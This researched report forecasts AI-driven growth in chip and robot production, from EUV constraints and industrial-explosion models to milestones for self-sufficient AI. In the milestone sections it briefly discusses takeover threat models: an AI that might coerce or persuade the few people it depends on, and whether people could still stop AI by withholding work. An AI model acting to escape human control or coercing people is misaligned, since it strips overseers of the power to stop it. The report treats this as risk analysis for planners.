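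A new lithography method could in principle remove the dependence on EUV machines, but the history of high-NA EUV, a version with larger optics that prints finer patterns, suggests this would be slow. ASML delivered the first machine of its newest high-NA model to full specification in 2025, after almost ten years of work. In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was using the technology for certain layers of some of its processors. TSMC does not plan to adopt it until 2030 or 2031.

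High-NA also extends a technology that ASML already understood. If half of the ten years had been desk work that AI could do ten times faster, development would still have taken five and a half years. A completely different method might need simpler machines, but chipmakers would have to qualify it for each layer before using it on products. Forecasters can reasonably leave new lithography out of a three-year forecast and give it a low probability in a ten-year one.

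Money has a better record of raising output. ASML plans to produce 48% more EUV machines in 2026 than it shipped in 2025, without AI that can do all desk work. Suppliers hesitate to expand because demand for chips is cyclical. A company that builds a second polishing hall for 2028 may not need it in 2030, when SEMI forecasts that equipment spending will fall. Customers can take on some of that risk through long-term orders or advance payments, and governments can do so through subsidies. If AI could do all desk work, investors would have a much stronger reason to fund expansion than they do today.

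The recent expansion also casts doubt on the 14% baseline. If 300 EUV machines were in use at the end of 2025, ASML's plans would increase that number by 22% in 2026, 23% in 2027 and 24% in 2028. Advanced processor capacity would grow more slowly, because memory makers take some of the machines and newer chips need EUV for more of their layers. But ordinary demand for AI chips may already have raised growth by as much as the engineer expected from far more capable AI.

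For a forecast of the next two to three years, the engineer's relative uplift of 20–30% is still a sensible central assumption, though it would be better with a higher baseline and a wider range. ASML's output would be a good indicator of whether the estimate is too low. The engineer would reconsider it if AI helped ASML increase production from 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. Current plans cover about a third of that increase. The estimate is a poor guide to the 2030s, when suppliers will have had time to build new factories and, in Forethought's much faster projections, robots do much of the building.

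## Calculating growth when machines help to build more machines

If robots build factories, each new factory can help build the next, and growth depends on how long the whole set of machines takes to produce another set. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have tried to calculate this. Their inputs are rough, but the arithmetic is simple, so an assessor can redo it with other numbers.

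### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves its algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots make more of them. "Room to grow" in the table is the factor by which each loop could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) before reaching physical limits. The paper describes these numbers as very rough.

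| Loop | Work that AI or robots take over | Delay before gains feed back | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chipmakers and toolmakers | Months to bring a technology into fabs, then many months to make the chips | About 65% | 10⁶ |
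| Chip production | Building and running fabs, from mining onwards | Years to build new fabs | About 80% | 10⁵, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect the loop in AI research to start first, because AI companies have all the data on their own research and the work is entirely on computers. They expect chip research to follow, because chip researchers pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves less to train on. They expect chip production to come last because it also needs advanced robots.

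A loop keeps accelerating if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop may or may not keep accelerating. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design raises output further. This is why chip production, the slowest loop, has the best odds of accelerating. Those odds exclude the effects of regulation and conflict, and the argument assumes that no scarce input limits robot production.

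The estimated time fabs would need to make as many new AI chips as already exist, which is the delay for chip technology, may be too short. The estimate is about 12 months because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about that often. But revenue also rises with prices, and manufacturers have been able to switch wafers from other products to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used about 12% of advanced processor wafers in 2025. Three more doublings would raise that share to 96% if the total number of wafers stayed the same, and further growth would then depend on new fabs.

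### Who would gain power

If the software loop is enough by itself, Davidson and colleagues expect power to go to whoever owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms, probably the United States and possibly a single company. If AI progress also needs better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence over it. A full-stack explosion, which needs all three loops, would also involve mines, builders and electricity companies. Davidson and colleagues expect power to be spread most widely in this case, and China and the Gulf states could play a large part.

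Davidson and Hadshar (2025) warn in *The Industrial Explosion* that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage, because growth compounds. If two countries have equal output and each can double it every year, one that starts two years earlier will have four times the other's output when the other starts. It will keep that ratio for as long as both grow at the same rate. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes the same point in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

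The leader may not be the country with the best AI, either. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Planners should therefore not assume that wide participation will last beyond the early years. Even in those years, a sole supplier such as ASML would have far more leverage than its share of the work suggests.

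### Ten times more output from human workers

In Davidson and Hadshar's account, the industrial explosion begins before robots are good enough to replace people. AI would monitor manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise each one in real time and coordinate whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains: workers become 2 times as productive, better organisation makes firms 3 times as productive, and 2 times as many people do manual work because AI has taken over desk jobs. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

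Each factor looks high. The first comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. This range is calculated by extending the measured spread to three standard deviations above the mean, assuming a bell curve. If a few workers are much better than a bell curve predicts, the best are further ahead than this, but advice through a headset is also less likely to bring everyone up to their level.

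For firms, the third part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a gain much smaller than a factor of three. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as better management and research. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. A third of a 50% gap is about 17%.

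The last factor makes more sense in rich countries, where many people work at desks, than in the world as a whole. The factors also overlap, because well-run firms tend to have good workers. Multiplied together, gains of 1.5, 1.17 and 1.2 times (the last is a guess) would roughly double output.

Even that assumes that other inputs keep up with the extra work. Ten times the output needs ten times as much steel, electricity and machine time, or ways to use less of them per unit. Better-directed technicians can't get ten times as many wafers out of a fab that already runs around the clock. The factor of 10 is better read as an upper estimate of what the workforce could handle than as a forecast of output.

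### Estimating the first doubling from factory capital

In the next stage, robots replace the human workers, and growth depends on how fast robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways.

One compares the value of factories with what they produce in a year. US manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturers would need 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to match the existing stock. (The note prints billions instead of trillions, which can't be right, because $5.4 billion wouldn't pay for one advanced fab. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses accounts from the same government agency, puts all private equipment and structures at about $27 trillion. The slip doesn't affect the ratio.)

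Two refinements partly offset each other. If each new machine starts work at once and helps to make the next, the doubling time falls to 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years. Machines also wear out. Assuming a tenth of the capital needs replacing each year, net growth falls from 48% to 38% a year and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then account for the time it takes to build complex factories, the cost of robots, and robots' ability to work day and night. They assume that the last of these roughly offsets or outweighs the other two. They also suppose that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Without the assumption about AI managers, the estimate stays near two years.

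### Estimating it from a robot's wages

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its purchase price. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in 100/240 of a year, or five months.

That is too fast, as the authors recognise, because the price covers only a small part of the cost of the robot's factory. Suppose the factory's owner spreads its construction cost over ten years of production. If robots have to double in one year, they must pay for a new factory in one year, so this part of the cost is ten times higher. If factory costs make up a share f of the $100,000, each robot really costs

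$100,000 × (1 − f + 10f).

A robot that earns $240,000 a year can cover this only if the share f is below about 16%. With a two-year doubling time, the multiplier is 5 and the robot earns $480,000 a year, so it can cover this at almost any value of f.

Building factories faster would also cost more. New factories normally take one to two years to build, and doubling every five months would mean building them in weeks. Together these corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price. They give this method less weight than the one based on factory capital. They are also less settled on the answer than the headline suggests. In the main text they put the first doubling at around a year, but the appendix ends with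 "a few years".

The more basic problem is that a robot needs motors, gears, chips and steel, and wages alone can't produce them, because workers also need machines and materials. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how little the payback time matters. Binder assumes a cheaper, $30,000 robot that pays for itself in about six weeks, yet the economy he models still takes about a year to double.

### Counting the missing inputs

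Binder's model starts with government tables that record what each of 398 US industries buys from every other. He adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and then calculates the fastest rate at which all of them could grow together if they reinvested everything. With only one industry, the formula would be

g = (1 − a − d) / k

where a is the value of inputs used up per dollar of output, d is the cost of replacing worn-out capital and k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. Suppose a is 0.45, d is 0.10 and k is 0.75. Then g is 0.6 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.6, or about 1.2 years. The full model does the same with tables of numbers in place of a, d and k.

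The results below assume that factories run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance. Each row adds a cost to the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Materials, machines and wear, with free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Harder mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
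| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots hardly slow the economy down because they are a small part of what it has to build. Wear matters more than the table suggests, because the model assumes that a machine wears out at the same rate however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to use, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower, which is still a small change.

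Natural resources limit growth mainly through energy. Poorer copper and iron ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. In a separate calculation, an economy that ran entirely on solar power and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79, so it would double in about a year and a half. That calculation assumes four hours of battery storage, but in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agrees with a reader that this isn't enough.

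These figures are for an economy already organised for growth, in which machinery makes up 16 times its present share of output. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the US economy would take to reach that state without anyone's consumption falling. Binder measures the economy's size by electricity because every industry needs it. With a half-year construction delay and a 50% savings rate, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. The 4.3-year figure is the relevant one for a forecast that starts from today's factories.

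The model also assumes that machines can do every necessary task. Economists who study automation often assume that machines can't, at least for a long time. They also often assume that tasks are complements, meaning that more of one can't easily make up for a lack of another. Jones and Tonetti build a model of this kind, in which automation gradually spreads through the production of both goods and ideas. For example, if each unit of output requires equal amounts of labor on 20 tasks, and machines take over 19 of them at almost no cost, output can rise 20-fold as everyone moves to the last task, but no further.

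Binder uses the same example to argue that the limit is mild, since AI would probably learn the last task before output had grown 20-fold. This is reasonable for the economy as a whole, where workers have years to retrain, but less convincing for chipmaking in the short run, because a waiter can't quickly replace a mirror polisher at Zeiss. If machines did only half the tasks, output could at most double.

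### When growth speeds itself up

So far the calculation has kept the doubling time constant. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shrink, because industries usually get better at making things as they make more of them. If robots cost half as much to build, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. They report that production had to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve costs in hardware, 2 to 10 times in energy and about 3 times in the whole economy. They guess that it will take 1 to 5 doublings for robots and the machines that make them.

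Take three, and suppose the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years. Growth is then twice as fast, so the next three take a year and a half, the three after that take nine months, and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

On paper, output becomes infinite after six years. In general, if the first doubling takes T years and the growth rate doubles after every n doublings, this happens after 2nT years.

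| Doublings of output before growth is twice as fast | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 12 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 40 years |

Nothing grows to infinity, so the series has to break down before then. The paper estimates that the Earth could power about a billion times as many humanoids as companies have made so far. Extrapolating to that number gives implausibly short doubling times: a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the most aggressive one. The paper uses biology to set a more believable limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day, so it suggests a minimum doubling time of days or weeks for machines.

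The assumption that carries the result is that every delay shrinks along with costs. Learning curves measure cost, and a cheaper factory doesn't necessarily take less time to build. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model of an economy in which new machines start work only after a delay. If the economy would grow at a rate r without delays, and each machine takes τ years to start work, the actual growth rate g satisfies

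g = r × e^(−gτ).

The exponential accounts for the economy's growth before a machine is ready, which makes the machine's relative contribution smaller. If r is 0.8 and the delay is two years, growth is 0.38 a year and output doubles in 1.8 years. If costs then halve four times, r rises to 12.8, and output doubles about every seven months, compared with every 20 days if there were no delay.

For forecasts of a few years, the learning curve hardly matters. With n = 3 and T = 1, the first three doublings take three years whether or not growth later speeds up. Better evidence on the first doubling would therefore improve these forecasts more than a better learning curve would.

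### How fast companies could make robots

The calculations above also assume that robots exist in large numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach about 64,000 in 2026. They don't trust this trend, because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They consider four-legged robots a better guide. Companies made about 81,000 of those in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months. Output of industrial robot arms was far larger, at 570,000, but takes about eight years to double.

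The study is about what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand almost unlimited. It starts with earlier emergencies. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock, and the ratio between the two. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching their video feed.

| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Ratio |
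|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the typical ratio, which leaves out rubber at one end and drones at the other. They suppose the shock comes at the end of 2027, when companies are making 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of wartime growth would raise that to between 10 and 30 million.

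They then check whether factories and parts could keep up. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

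Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful, except precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one at each joint. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid in the study's design needs six, so current supply is enough for about 500,000 robots a year if no other industry buys any. More dexterous hands would need many more gears. But reducers don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision, so suppliers can expand much faster than chipmakers. A 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, according to the study.

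Given these limits, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need unusually good luck. These figures exclude robots that build robots. They also depend on robots becoming useful by 2027, which is a demanding condition because the trials in fabs and server factories still involve only a handful of machines.

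The number of robots is unlikely to limit chipmaking. A thousand fabs, each with the 1,600 staff TSMC originally planned for Arizona, would employ 1.6 million people. If one robot could cover three shifts, as STMicroelectronics hopes, about 530,000 robots would replace all of them, which is roughly one year's output at the present limit on reducers. Making a robot that can service an etcher is harder than making enough robots.

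### Why estimates based on fabs are so much lower

The Samsung engineer's estimate implies that advanced chip capacity would double in a little over four years, while Forethought and Binder arrive at about one year. Construction time explains only part of the gap. Even if chipmaking needs twice as much capital per dollar of output as the economy in the delay example, so that r is 0.4, output would double in about 2.8 years with the same two-year delay.

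The two calculations differ mostly because they hold different things fixed. The engineer estimates what AI could add over the next two to three years, with ASML and its suppliers much as they are now. Binder assumes that robots can already do all the work. His model has no bottlenecks because he lets every industry grow in proportion, including the toolmakers and their suppliers.

The tables are also too coarse to show a shortage of one machine. Even with 398 industries, spending on EUV machines is a small part of a broad category. The model also covers a closed US economy, whereas EUV machines come from the Netherlands and use German mirrors. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argues that leading-edge chips could well be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that companies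 could make up for long delays by expanding the sector more. He adds that he hasn't studied the question in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

Binder's reply is stronger for the economy than for AI hardware. A robot economy could run many of its machines on older types of chip that don't need EUV. It would also need few chips if Binder is right to assume that one eight-processor server can do the work of more than a hundred people, though that figure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. But a forecast of AI hardware is about leading-edge chips, whose output can't grow faster than their scarcest input for long. If robots, steel and electricity all doubled every year while ASML's output grew by 30% a year, the economy would be 16 times as large after four years, but ASML would be making only 2.9 times as many EUV machines.

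A forecaster can use both kinds of estimate by applying them to different periods. Suppose advanced chip capacity grows by 17% a year for three years, until robots can do all the work in the supply chain, and then doubles over the next four years. The first doubling of electricity in Binder's model takes about that long. After the full seven years, capacity would be about 3.2 times today's. If it doubled every year from the start, it would be 128 times today's.

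## Choosing milestones and putting dates on them

The seven-year example assumed that robots would be able to do all the work in the supply chain after three years, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. To replace that figure with a forecast, a planner has to decide what event would count as reaching this milestone and how to tell whether it has happened.

### What makes a milestone usable

A milestone is an event that a forecaster defines in advance and assigns a date or probability. "Robots can run a fab" is a poor milestone because two people could watch the same fab and disagree about whether it had happened. "Robots do 90% of the planned cleanings of one type of etcher in a working fab for six months" is better because an outsider could check it against the maintenance records. Writing the test down first also makes it harder to change later. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*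 describes how people treated chess as a test of intelligence until computers could play it, then dismissed it as tree search.

The milestone should also be relevant to a decision and come early enough to inform it. A college deciding whether to open a two-year course for fab technicians needs to know how much maintenance work will be left for its graduates, and it would learn almost nothing about that from the first robot to load a wafer carrier.

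A forecaster also has to choose between capability (what a machine can do under stated conditions) and deployment (how much of the work machines do). The gap between them can be wide. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* reports that more than 20,000 humanoids were made in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024, while real-world use grew by about 10%. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* finds a similar gap in desk work, where models matched experts on a benchmark of realistic job tasks but the economic effects stayed small.

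Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* uses the share of US ride-hailing trips made in driverless cars as an example. This is a good deployment measure because it is a single number and shows progress long before it reaches 100%. The equivalent for a fab would be the share of maintenance hours that people still work.

Investment doesn't measure capability or deployment. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews a prediction that funding for humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find uses that customers would pay for. But funding rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, and the doubts about paying uses may still prove right.

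### Self-sufficient AI and AI production supremacy

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone because she found "AGI" too vague to argue about. AI systems would meet it if, after every human suddenly died, they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely using the chips, factories, power plants and robots they already had. They would have to keep the power grid running and, to grow, mine quartz, make wafers and build new data centres. She thought such systems might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten, by early 2036.

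The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. An AI that could run every mine and fab would not meet it if people were still doing the work and there were too few robots to take over. Cotra accepts this because she expects AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

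The milestone for self-sufficient AI sets no minimum speed of growth. An AI population that added 1% to its stock of chips each year would meet it, so the limits on EUV machines matter less here than in a growth forecast, even though a couple of years seems short when a single fab takes about three years and ASML is taking orders for 2028. For the same reason, AI could become self-sufficient without rapid growth in AI hardware. Output could also grow quickly before then, while several thousand people still did essential jobs.

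The milestone's main weakness is that nobody can run the test. Cotra expects a period in which robots do much of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining people are. She chose the milestone mainly because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three thresholds for any sector of the economy. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes fabs, toolmakers, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. The outputs in the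 table are invented to show the difference.

| AI production | With people and AI | Without people | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 5 | 70 |
| Parity | 100 | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 5 |

Adequacy isn't quite enough for self-sufficiency. Suppose the sector's normal output would add 30% a year to its stock of machines, and 10% of the stock wears out each year. If machines working alone produced only 5% of normal output, they would add 1.5% a year and lose 10%, so the AI population would shrink until it failed. Supremacy is far beyond both, and Cotra thinks that by then people would be worse than useless at practically any physical task with a measurable result.

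She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn physical skills. Production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate. For chips, however, that work includes making Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's machines and running test wafers for months, so the gaps between research milestones are a poor guide to the gaps between production milestones.

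### Cotra against Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disputed Cotra's forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never arrives. Cotra's forecast therefore reaches 50% by about 2036, and Lee's around 2076.

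Lee's main evidence is how slowly working robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels, carry lunches around a university campus. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects that once a humanoid prototype can do what a person can, it will take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks agrees about the general pattern, writing that getting a system to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

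Lee and Cotra disagree about why today's humanoids aren't very useful. Lee blames the bodies, especially the hands, which have nothing like the touch sensors of a human hand. Brooks has argued that engineers lack even the sensors to record the touch data that robots would need to learn from. Cotra thinks the AI is the bigger limitation, as it was in self-driving cars. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, adds that robots may not need human senses, since self-driving cars make up for weaker vision with lidar and radar.

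An assessor can partly settle this by having a skilled person operate the robot remotely. If the person can do the job through the robot's cameras and grippers, the body is good enough but the AI is not. Lam's Dextro is weak evidence for Cotra's view, because it already cleans etch chambers under human control, though it doesn't do the whole job. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, which fits the evidence from etchers and server trays.

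The need for frequent repairs is a stronger objection. Lee contrasts a prototype that needs repairs after a few days with a human body that works for decades. Cotra asks whether a steady doubling of robot production would justify extrapolating, as it does for solar panels. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once production takes off, but says we can't predict from this when a robot's elbow motor will stop wearing out in a week.

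How much robot breakdowns matter depends on who does the repairs. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work and takes another robot five hours to fix. Robots would spend about 5% of their working time on repairs, which a self-sufficient AI could easily sustain. If each repair took 100 hours, including the work of making the parts, robots would have no time for anything else. A company has a stricter standard, because it can hire a technician or buy a fixed arm instead. It should ask suppliers for the working hours between failures and the labour hours per repair, as well as the price.

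Lee's objection about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people haven't written down, applies directly to fabs. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because doing so is profitable, and that more general AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

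Her first reply is the better one for chipmaking. An AI that learns by experiment still has to wait for wafers. It could run many unrelated experiments in parallel, but if each round takes four months and depends on the one before, ten rounds would take more than three years. Learning from people who already know the answer avoids most of that wait, but only if fabs record what their technicians and engineers do while those people still work there.

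Even an AI that could run a fab would depend on work in thousands of other places. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be there for the other 1%. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most such tasks at about the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing.

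Experience with driverless taxis supports Lee so far. Brooks describes three groups of people behind Waymo's cars: agents who talk to passengers, staff who send the cars instructions, and gig workers who go out to shut doors left open. Better AI could replace the first two groups, but shutting a door requires something physically present at the car. Small needs like this add up. If 10,000 mines, factories and power stations each needed one person on site at all hours, and covering each post took five people, the chain would need 50,000 people spread across those sites.

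The last dispute is about whether profit will drive automation. Lee asks whether a fab would run much faster without people, and if not, what its owner would gain besides saving their wages. Collier points out that American fabs struggle to find trained staff. Cotra says the pressure to automate will come from AI companies that want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that scarce expertise limits how many can be built more than routine labour does.

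TSMC's original Arizona plan called for 1,600 staff and 240,000 wafers a year. If each employee costs $100,000 a year and each wafer sells for $15,000, staff would cost $160 million a year and revenue would be $3.6 billion, so replacing everyone would save about 4% of revenue. The faster cleaning in the earlier maintenance example, which raised output by 5.6%, would bring in about $200 million a year before the cost of materials. A fab owner therefore has at least as much reason to shorten maintenance stops as to replace staff. Companies seeking profit will probably use robots in the jobs that hold up production, but they have little reason to automate the last few jobs, which self-sufficiency requires.

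Cotra's forecast also gives some weight to a route other than humanoids, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory work and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this route could take decades. A planner who leaves it out should use lower odds than Cotra's.

### A ladder of weaker milestones

Cotra suspects that weaker milestones will be more useful for policy. She would track how many people an AI population still needs and how much training they must have. She guesses that it needs tens of millions of people today. She thinks the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters because an AI might persuade or coerce a thousand. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society by directing human workers through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those workers, but that it would need tens of millions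 of them.

The ladder below turns these ideas into tests. A planner can change the suggested thresholds, as long as they do so before making the forecast.

| Step | Test | Type | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robots do one whole maintenance job | For six months in a working fab, robots do 90% of planned cleanings of one etcher type with no human operator, and the etchers pass their first tests as often as after cleaning by technicians | Capability in real production | Which technicians to train |
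| 2. AI replaces experience | Newcomers with eight weeks' training, guided by AI, bring a new fab to a good yield as fast as an experienced crew | Capability | Where to build fabs |
| 3. A fab needs few people | A leading-edge fab runs for a year on a tenth of today's human hours per wafer, counting contractors and remote operators | Deployment | How many technicians to train |
| 4. The supply chain needs few people | Fewer than a million people, from mines to data centres, do work whose absence would stop production within a year | Deployment | Which workers and sites to protect in an emergency |
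| 5. The supply chain needs nobody | Mines, power plants, toolmakers and fabs that supply one another run and expand for two years without human work | Deployment | Whether people could still stop AI by refusing to work |

The first two steps could come in either order. The second would address Lee's point about tacit knowledge, because the newcomers could succeed only if the AI had the expertise they lacked. The fourth needs the survey of the whole supply chain that Cotra would like someone to do. That survey should count only the people production depends on, who are fewer than the people companies employ.

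Counting human hours also avoids a disagreement about which kinds of automation to watch. Lee treats humanoids as the warning sign, and would conclude that people are still essential if only specialised robots spread. Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain as progress towards self-sufficiency. On the ladder, a wheeled arm and a humanoid count equally if they save the same number of hours.

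### What published forecasts put dates on

Most AGI forecasts don't help much with the ladder because they leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Under the survey's definition, an AGI system must be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. A system could meet this definition even if no robot had ever opened an etcher. FutureSearch tracks forecasts by several AI researchers under a similar definition, which covers only "purely cognitive labor".

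The median expert in the institute's survey gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, say 2047. Because the 2050 median assumes that the panel will agree this century, the experts' overall probability reaches 50% later, when the conditional probability is 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that at around 2057.

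The panel may have underestimated how quickly AI is improving at software. It expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. A planner could use a revised AGI date for the desk work in the 36-month fab project, but not for the manual work.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting platform, includes a physical test. Besides passing tests of conversation and knowledge, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people. One successful demonstration is enough, so the test doesn't measure reliability, speed or cost. The median forecast on the question page was April 2030 in February 2025, and the platform's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 in July 2026. These dates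 are for a system that passes every test, so they aren't forecasts for the model car alone.

Yann Rivière, co-author of the Epoch AI study on robot production, has posted more specific questions about robots on Metaculus under the username exmateriae. The table gives their values in October 2026.

| Event | Community estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Robots on sale can build IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | 32 |
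| Robots on sale can build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 | 23 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |
| Someone launches a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 60% | 21 |

The question about building a computer is the closest to making AI hardware, because it involves seating components and plugging in connectors, but none of these questions is about a fab. In June, the forecast date for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. The question has so few forecasters that a handful of new answers could explain the six-month shift.

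A stricter requirement in a forecasting question can move the estimated date by years. In October 2025, the estimate for a reliable general household robot was August 2032, while Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) gave July 2041 for a robot on sale that can "reliably and safely" change a baby's nappy. Replacing a seal in an etcher may be more like changing a nappy, because even a rare mistake can have serious consequences.

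The forecast that comes closest to covering automated factories also covers other AI capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave economists a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which robots perform all tasks in autonomous factories, and AI outperforms all software engineers and works at the level of highly competent chief executives. The economists gave an average 14% chance that this scenario as a whole would be the closest match to reality, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance of autonomous factories.

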